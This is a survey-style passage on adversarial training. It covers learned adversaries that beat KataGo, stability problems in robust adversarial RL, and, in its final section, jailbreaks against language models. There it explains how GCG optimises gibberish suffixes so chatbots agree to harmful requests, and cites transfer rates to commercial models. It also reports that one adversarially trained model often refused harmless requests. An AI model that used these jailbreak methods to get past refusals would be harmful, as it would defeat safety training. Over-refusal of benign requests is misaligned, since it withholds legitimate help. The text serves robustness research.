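An adversary that treats the victim as a black box has to learn how the victim behaves by trial and error. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave the adversary access to the victim's network while the two played simulated football. At each step, the adversary's policy took as input the game state together with the victim's action probabilities, its critic's estimate of the return, the activations of its last hidden layer, or all three. The adversary still learned by reinforcement learning, because no gradient runs from the victim's network through the game to the reward.

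Across 20 victims, adversaries that received the activations did as well after 5 million steps as a black-box adversary did after 50 million, and they finished stronger. Casper and colleagues point out that this favours defenders, since developers can usually look inside their own agents and attackers usually can't. But in their one experiment using such an adversary for defence, with RARL on the two-legged HalfCheetah, the agent became no more robust than it did with an ordinary adversary.

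### The attack on KataGo

The simulated wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass.

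KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

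The attack on KataGo assumes gray-box access, in which the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but cannot see the weights or compute gradients. The adversary has a smaller network and its own tree search. When that search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it samples a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo chooses moves as the adversary does. This ignores KataGo's search, which would take far more computation to imitate.

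The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo first. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version, and later gave KataGo more search.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones elsewhere, and when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, ending the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, the scattered stones kept the territory around them from counting for KataGo. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an earlier version of the work, relied on this attack.

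Some observers objected that a human would also have passed, because human players agree to remove hopeless stones before they count. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to play by them. They also added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing early, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then ran the attack again on the patched program.

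The second adversary found a flaw that was much harder to remove. It builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary also worked against KataGo without the passing rule:

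| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in each of five positions taken from lost games.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics card. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%. Much of the adversary's training computation went into running KataGo's own search during the games. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played.

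This adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server it played over 2,300 games and ranked at beginner level. Its search modeled human opponents as if they moved like KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though the researchers doubt it mattered much. Its losses to amateurs play the same role in the argument as the masking test. An opponent that beats KataGo by playing better Go would also beat a novice, so this one must exploit a weakness specific to KataGo.

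The weakness does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. An expert player on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

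### KataGo's retraining

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded with adversarial training in December 2022. Wu hand-picked positions from the adversary's games and added similar ones for contrast. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions. Five months later, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then continued training their adversary against the new networks for 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary won 47% of games against the new KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000, still by capturing a ring. It had partly specialised in its new victim, and its win rate against the old KataGo dropped from 97% to 56%.

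### Three defences against old and new adversaries

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more extensive defences would withstand attack. The team followed KataGo's own retraining for another year and tried two defences of their own.

One defence used nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer trained from scratch by self-play, without exposure to any attacks.

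In this table, the numbers in brackets are the victim's visits per move, and the last column gives the new adversary's total training computation as a share of the victim's:

| Victim | Earlier adversary won | New adversary won | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) | 13% |
| The same | 0% | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 9% |
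| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 26% |
| The same | about 3% (300) | 81% (512) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

For the December 2023 network and the transformer, the earlier adversary is the original one. For the May 2024 network, it is the adversary that had won 65% against that network's predecessor, and for the nine-round network, it is the adversary from the previous round. Most of the computation in the transformer's 467% had gone into the original adversary, and adapting that adversary to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer had.

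Nearly all the new adversaries won by capturing a ring of stones, though the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. The exception was the adversary that won 91% against the December 2023 network, by setting up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had to learn to stop each variation of the ring attack separately. Tseng and colleagues note that a person who has learned to stop one ring attack can almost certainly stop them all, and that an amateur can counter every one of the new adversaries' attacks virtually 100% of the time.

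So a high win rate against the adversary used in training is little evidence that KataGo will beat the next one. PGD training protected image classifiers much more broadly, probably because PGD reaches nearly the same loss wherever it starts. Adversaries for Go depend much more on where their training starts. Against KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training, the adversary that had trained through all nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which started from an early version of the original, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

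Nine rounds of defence made KataGo much harder to beat when it searched deeply, and the two adversaries that trained against it without access to the earlier rounds stopped improving before they could beat it at 4,096 visits. But at 256 visits KataGo was no harder to attack than before, and an adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original network beat the final one in 66% of games.

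### Why the rings are hard to learn

According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. A comment in the online discussion they cite, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, offers a possible explanation. The network may pass counts of free neighbouring points from stone to stone, and in a ring these counts can travel round and come back. Large rings in real danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so self-play provides few examples from which to learn a better method. The commenter was more than 70% confident that convolution combined with scarce data is the main cause.

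The transformer's failure is evidence against the convolution part of this explanation, although a much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. They consider self-play the more likely cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may never face one that exploits its mistakes about rings. Littman's football player that trained against a copy of itself had a similar weakness.

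### Whether more rounds would help

In the 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. Their adversary had improved more slowly against the retrained network than against the original, and by their rough extrapolation it would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits. Later results make this look optimistic for the defender. An adversary trained from the one that had reached 47% a year earlier won 75% of games against the May 2024 network after only 293 more GPU-days. The two networks had different designs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer network had also trained on ring positions for more than three times as long.

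Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Finding new attacks is therefore the bottleneck, so they recommend developing attacks that are more varied and require less computation. They also suggest alternatives to adversarial training, such as learning against a population of strategies or updating the program while an attacker is still probing it.

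Gleave was less hopeful, telling Scientific American that "these vulnerabilities will be difficult to eliminate". In the same article, Wu described strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent fails, instead of training an adversary to find them. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions rather than only the best one. Tseng's group asked for varied attacks that need little compute, and MADRID comes much closer to this than the KataGo attack, whose tree search needs a lot of compute.

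*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts what the adversary may do. Gleave's group had studied only zero-sum games because in a cooperative task such as driving, another player may be able to exploit even the best possible policy. A driver who rams other cars, for example, does not reveal a flaw in how they drive. The 2025 method therefore looks for

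$$\min_{\pi_M} U_v(\pi_\alpha, \pi_v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in BR(\pi_M),$$

where π_v is the victim's policy, U_v is the victim's expected return and BR(π_M) is the set of best responses to an auxiliary player M. The adversary, π_α, must play as well as it can for itself with that auxiliary player, so ramming is allowed only if it would pay off with some possible partner. The trainer controls the adversary indirectly, by choosing the auxiliary player whose best response does the victim the most harm. In the adversarial training version, the victim learns at the same time to increase its own return.

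## Why two learners trained together can fail, and the repairs (2020–2026)

The adversary that beat KataGo trained against a frozen victim, so its problem stayed the same while it learned. In RARL the protagonist and the adversary both learn, and every update to one changes the problem the other has to solve. The two may keep adapting to each other without converging. The protagonist may also learn to resist only the adversary it trained with, or the adversary may become so strong that the task is impossible.

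### Cycling in a game of two numbers

Suppose one player chooses x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player gains by moving alone. If both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

$$x' = x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y' = y + 0.1\,x.$$

From (1, 1) the players move to (0.9, 1.1). Squaring and adding the two equations gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. The players circle the solution once every 63 steps and drift outwards. They start 1.4 units away and are about 17 units away after 500 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it.

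If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the drift stops, but their distance from the solution stays between about 1.35 and 1.41, so they never reach it. Letting each player find its best reply before the other moves doesn't help either. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, best replies lead from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to the start. But the average of these four corners is the solution, which is why some repairs keep many versions of each player instead of only the latest.

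### A linear system that RARL destabilises

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested RARL on a problem for which control theory supplies the exact answer. (This is Kaiqing Zhang, not the Zhang who led the work on SA-MDPs.) The state follows a linear equation,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t,$$

where u is the protagonist's action and w the adversary's. At each step the protagonist pays Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w². The last term is the price of the disturbance, which counts against the adversary. The best policies are linear, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so when the state is a single number, each player has only one number to learn.

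In their main example A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Each step then multiplies the state by m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the system is stable if m is between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is a geometric series with the sum

$$\frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2}{1 - m^2}.$$

The solution is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, which gives m = 0.36.

Suppose training starts from K = −4.6 and L = 0, where m is 0.63 and the state shrinks at every step. The adversary then improves L while K stays fixed. As L approaches 2.47, m approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, but the numerator is still about 9.5, so the cost grows without limit. The adversary's gradient therefore leads to instability, where the cost is undefined and learning can't continue.

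A better starting point, K = −6.6, only delays the problem. The adversary converges to its best reply, L = −2.56, and the system stays stable. The protagonist then improves K while L stays frozen, and the numerator becomes K² − 12.6. As K approaches −2.92, m again approaches 1, but this time the numerator is negative, so the cost falls towards minus infinity. The frozen adversary keeps pushing in proportion to the state and is penalised for each push, so the protagonist can lower its cost by letting the state grow.

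Zhang, Hu and Başar repaired this by letting the protagonist take one small step at a time and retraining the adversary to its best reply after each step. They proved that this converges to the solution and keeps the system stable throughout, provided the first K already withstands the worst disturbance. This requires an H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances, to be below 1. This norm is about 1.3 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. If it is too high, the trainer can first adjust K to lower it. After that, even a simple scheme with one update per player converged in their example.

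Pinto and colleagues listed more stable training among RARL's benefits. The linear examples show that RARL doesn't guarantee stability, but they don't contradict the team's measurements or show how often RARL fails on robots, where the adversary's forces have a fixed limit. In the linear game, only the penalty R_w restrains the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) also proves convergence for a two-loop method, even with disturbances during learning, but again only for linear systems.

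### Anticipating the adversary, or adding noise

Goodfellow and colleagues had remarked that a classifier trained on FGSM examples cannot anticipate how the adversary will react to a change in its weights. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, built this anticipation into the protagonist's gradient. (Peide Huang led this work, and is neither of the Huangs mentioned earlier.) In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other replies. With the protagonist as leader, the gradient of its return f is

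$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi},$$

where θ stands for the protagonist's weights, ψ for the adversary's, and ψ* for the adversary's best reply. The second term estimates how the adversary will respond to a change in θ and how much that response will matter. In a zero-sum game it vanishes once the adversary has reached its best reply, so there it can help only while the adversary is still catching up.

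In the xy game this term makes the players converge. Computing it requires dividing by a second derivative, which is zero here, but the method adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid this. If that constant is 1, the first player's update becomes x′ = x − 0.1(y + x). The extra x pulls the player towards zero, and the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average.

Peide Huang's group tested the method on a simulated moon lander, with an adversary that delayed the lander's commands by up to ten steps. Training was steadier than with ordinary gradient updates, and results varied less between runs. The drawback is the number of second derivatives, which grows with the square of the number of weights. An adversary with 10,000 weights has 100 million second derivatives, although approximations can avoid computing them all.

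*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) looks for a probability distribution over policies for each player instead of a single best policy. In the game with four corners, a player that picks −1 or 1 by tossing a coin gives its opponent nothing to exploit. To find such distributions for neural networks, the method adds random noise to every gradient step, which keeps the weights moving among good policies. In the later comparisons shown below, this gave some robustness but hurt ordinary performance.

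### Overfitting to one adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind at one spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there and stumbles when the wind stops or turns. The usual kind of adversary adds random variation around a single average force, so it cannot represent a strong, steady wind that may come from either side.

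Their remedy was to train several adversaries from different random starting weights. Each episode used one adversary, chosen at random, and the others did not learn from it. If the protagonist adapted too closely to one adversary, another could exploit that weakness. The adversaries acted through the robot's own controls, with up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum strength.

To test for overfitting, they made each protagonist play against adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists that had trained with one adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against the others. Those that had trained with three did about equally well against all of them. This could also mean that the groups of three were weaker adversaries, so a second test used changes in friction that no agent had trained on. The average rewards over ten runs were:

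| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

Training with more adversaries clearly helped on Hopper and HalfCheetah but made almost no difference on Ant. On Hopper, the gain came from five of the eight friction tests. In the other three, agents trained with three or five adversaries scored about 600, while agents trained with random mass and friction scored about 1,700.

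That last method, domain randomisation, has no adversary. It beat every learned adversary on two of the three robots, but it had the advantage that Vinitsky and colleagues had specified in advance which physical properties would vary and by how much. It failed on HalfCheetah because the agent learned to run well on slippery ground at the expense of its performance at other friction levels. With a better range of friction values, it beat the learned adversaries there too. A learned adversary is therefore most useful when the developer does not know what will change.

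On Hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries and then generally declined as more were added, up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. Total experience was fixed, so each adversary in a larger group had less to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this caused the decline but did not establish it.

### Impossible tasks and regret

An adversary's task is usually easier than the controller's. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They constrain the adversary with a condition from control theory that limits how far disturbances can build up, but this requires some knowledge of the system's dynamics.

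Peide Huang's group observed such a collapse in a driving task. The protagonist had to merge onto a motorway while an adversary controlled another car in the main lane. Within about 20 training iterations, the adversary learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter. The protagonist's reward then stayed at its minimum for the rest of training, because nothing it tried made any difference.

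Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, changed what the adversary earns. Their method, PAIRED, adds a third learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same task as the protagonist. The adversary designs the environment, for example by placing walls in a maze, and its reward is the protagonist's regret:

$$\text{regret} = U(\pi^A) - U(\pi^P),$$

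where U is the return and π^A and π^P are the policies of the antagonist and the protagonist. If the goal is walled in, both agents score 0 and the adversary earns nothing. If the maze is trivial, both score perhaps 0.9 and it again earns nothing. A maze in which the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1 earns it 0.7. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

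Decision theorists already knew this rule as minimax regret, which Savage proposed as an alternative to Wald's rule of preparing for the worst outcome. Dennis and colleagues proved that when success and failure are far apart in reward, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided such a policy exists. In their experiments, PAIRED agents also did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case mazes. However, the proof assumes exact regret, while PAIRED estimates regret from an antagonist that is still learning. If the antagonist can't yet solve a difficult maze either, the adversary gets no reward for it, just as if the maze were impossible.

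Peide Huang's group mixed the two objectives. Their adversary maximises α times the protagonist's loss plus (1 − α) times the best return that another agent can achieve in the same environment. Setting α = 1 gives RARL's objective, and α = 0.5 corresponds to regret. On the moon lander task, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious, and 0 left it fragile.

### A limit on difficulty

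Training with regret doesn't completely exclude impossible tasks, nor does it prepare an agent for the hardest tasks that are possible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduces FARR, a method that lets the developer set a minimum return, λ. An environment is feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible environment and otherwise minimises the protagonist's return, as in RARL.

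In one example, an adversary hides a bowl in an easy cabinet, an awkward one or a locked one, and a robot decides whether to look for it. An ordinary adversary always uses the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to look. With the penalty, the adversary uses the awkward cabinet and the robot learns to fetch the bowl.

A second example shows a limitation of regret. An agent on a small platform surrounded by lava searches for a hidden goal. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, or 15 points if it enters the lava, even when the goal is there. An ordinary adversary always puts the goal in the lava, and the agent learns to jump in at once, since −15 is better than −20. Regret does not rule out such goals, because an agent that searches without success loses about 5 points more than one that jumps in immediately. FARR with λ = −10 excludes them, and its agent had the best worst-case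 score on reachable goals.

FARR also did well on three MuJoCo robots, where the adversary controlled the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso. Ordinary worst-case training failed on all three, while regret and domain randomisation matched FARR only at some values of λ. But FARR's adversary hardly learns, since it proposes environments at random. The method trains a separate agent on each environment to check whether it is feasible.

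Lanier and colleagues also avoided simultaneous training. They used policy space response oracles, a method that keeps all earlier policies of both players and repeatedly computes the best mixture for each side. When they instead trained all the agents together in the lava game, both FARR and PAIRED cycled, and neither reached a worst-case reward above −9, so a better objective for the adversary did not remove the instability of two players learning at once.

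### Raising the adversary's rationality by degrees

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* keeps RARL's forces but starts with an adversary that chooses them almost at random. The method, QARL, gives the adversary a policy of the form

$$\nu(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-J(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where J is the protagonist's expected return after the adversary's action a, and the temperature α controls how random the choice is. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 0 and another leaves it with 10. At α = 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time. At α = 10 it does so 73% of the time, and at α = 1 almost always. QARL lowers the temperature gradually, but only while the protagonist's return stays above a set minimum.

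Averaged over 15 MuJoCo tasks, the changes relative to SAC trained without an adversary were:

| Method | Performance | Robustness to changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin sampling | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised as the protagonist improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The fourth method used the same kind of curriculum as QARL but adjusted the strength of the pushes instead of how well the adversary chose them. It did far worse, so a gradual start alone does not explain QARL's result. The Langevin and fixed-schedule adversaries acted through the protagonist's controls, while the others applied external forces, so those two rows are harder to compare with the rest.

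### Risk sensitivity and critic consistency

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* builds on QARL and calls its method RACER. It weakens the adversary when the robot is already in trouble, since pushing a robot that is about to fall teaches it little. The adversary's reward becomes

$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big),$$

where r_p is the protagonist's reward and R(s) is a measure of risk. For the two-legged walker, for example, the risk rises when its torso drops below a height of 1.2. The adversary then loses reward by driving the robot into dangerous states. In a test on the walker, this led to higher returns, whereas strengthening the attack in those states badly destabilised training.

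The second change concerns the critics. SAC trains two of them and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Under attack the two can drift far apart. If they estimate 100 and 40 and the true value is 70, the lower estimate is much too pessimistic. RACER therefore adds a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S + \delta)},$$

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average size, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by S makes the penalty less dependent on the scale of the rewards.

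After training, each protagonist stayed frozen while a new adversary learned to beat it. The average returns over five runs, with standard deviations, were:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin sampling | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
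| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but most of its leads over QARL are small compared with the variation across five runs. On the cart there is practically no difference. QARL is no better than RARL on two of these tasks, despite the large advantage reported in its own paper. The effect of the critic penalty is erratic. On the walker, a weight of 0.0001 raised the robustness score from 214 to 264, but a weight of 0.001 lowered it to 205. The risk measure depends on thresholds that someone has to set for each robot, so RACER needs some of the expert knowledge that a learned adversary was supposed to replace.

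### What a second learner costs

Wong, Rice and Kolter trained CIFAR-10 models in 12 minutes with FGSM from a random start and in 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. Neither attack has weights of its own, so neither needs retraining when the model changes.

How much experience a learned adversary needs depends on how the two players share it. In the QARL and RACER experiments, each player had its own five episodes of up to 500 steps in each of 200 rounds, or up to half a million steps per player. Vinitsky and colleagues updated both players from the same episodes, so the adversary required no extra simulation. A single run took about 12 hours on six processor cores, and they budgeted as much time for training without an adversary as for training with five. All their experiments, including the search for good settings, took about 22,000 processor hours. FARR is more demanding because each round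 trains three agents to judge feasibility alongside one protagonist. A single MuJoCo experiment with FARR took roughly 72 hours.

These times come from different tasks and machines, so they don't show how the cost of PGD in computing time compares with that of a learned adversary. They also don't reflect how hard it is to tell whether training has worked. A high return during training may mean that the protagonist is robust or that its adversary is weak, so Vinitsky and colleagues had to choose their settings on separate test tasks. Researchers can check a PGD result by rerunning the attack with more steps and new starting points. To do the equivalent check with a learned adversary, they have to freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it, which takes another full round of reinforcement learning.

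## The same change in language models, from token gradients to trained attackers (2022–2026)

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chatbots built on these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model comply anyway. Red teaming is the deliberate search for such failures. Adversarial training means finding jailbreaks that work on the current model and training it to resist them. Gradient methods and learned adversaries overlapped in time for language models too. Gradient-guided attacks on text date from at least 2017, DeepMind researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in early 2022, and the best-known gradient attack on chatbots followed about a year and a half later.

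### Why FGSM does not carry over to text

FGSM changes every pixel by a small amount, and the result is still a picture. A prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two tokens. The model's first layer converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient ends at a point that matches no token, so it can't be typed into a prompt. Suppose one token has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and its nearest neighbour has (0.6, 0.9). An FGSM step of 0.05 might move the first to (0.95, 0.25), and rounding to the nearest token gives back the original. A step long enough to reach the neighbour may be too long for the linear approximation behind FGSM.

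No norm identifies which changes preserve meaning, either, since adding the single token "not" can reverse a sentence and a paraphrase can change every token but keep the sense. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) add that limiting visible changes would serve little purpose, because people do not check prompts before a model reads them. They propose limiting the number of model evaluations the attacker can use, as a measure of computation.

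Trainers of image classifiers could give every altered picture the original's label because the changes were small. With text, an attacker has to preserve the request some other way. It can leave the request untouched and add text after it, so a refusal is still the right answer. If it rewrites the request, someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

### Searching over tokens with the gradient as a guide

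Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took the first course. Their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and looks for the tokens that minimise

$$L = -\log p(t \mid x, \text{suffix}),$$

where x is the request and t is an opening that agrees to it. A model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on.

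A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, so GCG uses gradients to guide its search. It represents each position as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list estimates how much each possible replacement would change the loss. This is the same linear approximation that FGSM uses, but here it is often wrong because replacing one token with another is a large change. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

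Checking the swaps was essential. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, GCG made the model produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly. Two methods that followed gradients through a continuous version of the text succeeded on none. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

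The search was far too slow for ordinary adversarial training. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card, according to *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models. Jain and colleagues estimated that such attacks took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, so they tried adversarial training with harmful prompts written by people instead. GCG succeeded 95% to 96% of the time after this training, compared with 96% without it. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it repeated a single token in reply to almost every prompt.

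Jain and colleagues got better results with a much simpler defence, which filtered out prompts to which a language model assigned too low a probability. Because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, the filter caught practically every attack, though it also blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, depending on the version.

### Training on the results of the search

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2, a method that makes adversarial training with GCG practical by reusing attack prompts instead of starting each search afresh. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. It also resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The training loss makes a refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable, and a third term, computed on ordinary conversations,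 preserves the model's usefulness. The run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. At 20 minutes each, 4,000 fresh searches would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The model had been trained on attacks like GCG, and it improved less against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary language.

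The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, half a point below a comparable model, and the team concluded that training had preserved general performance. But in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that the model often refused harmless requests. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they put prompts into the chat format in the safety tests but not in the usefulness tests.

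### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues also questioned whether a training attack must consist of real words. Their adversary adds a separate perturbation to each token's embedding, within a budget of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, and takes ten steps along the sign of the gradient. This is essentially PGD, except that the adversary steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. R2D2 used about 128 times as much computation for each attack, and 299 times as much for the whole training.

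They applied this to five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and report that the models also became much more robust to GCG, PAIR and other attacks made of real tokens. They tested only 40 requests because the attacks were slow. The reason the protection carries over is not obvious, since swapping a token usually moves its embedding much further than the budget allows. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation, derived for a simplified attention model that learns from examples in its prompt.

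Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation deeper into the network. They expected the hidden activations to represent features more abstractly than the input does, so they let PGD alter the activations at four layers. They combined this with perturbed embeddings and compared it with plain refusal training on Llama 3 8B:

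| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack that supplies the start of the answer succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Training with the perturbations took nine times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap between the two adversarial methods was smaller in GPU hours, about 36-fold.

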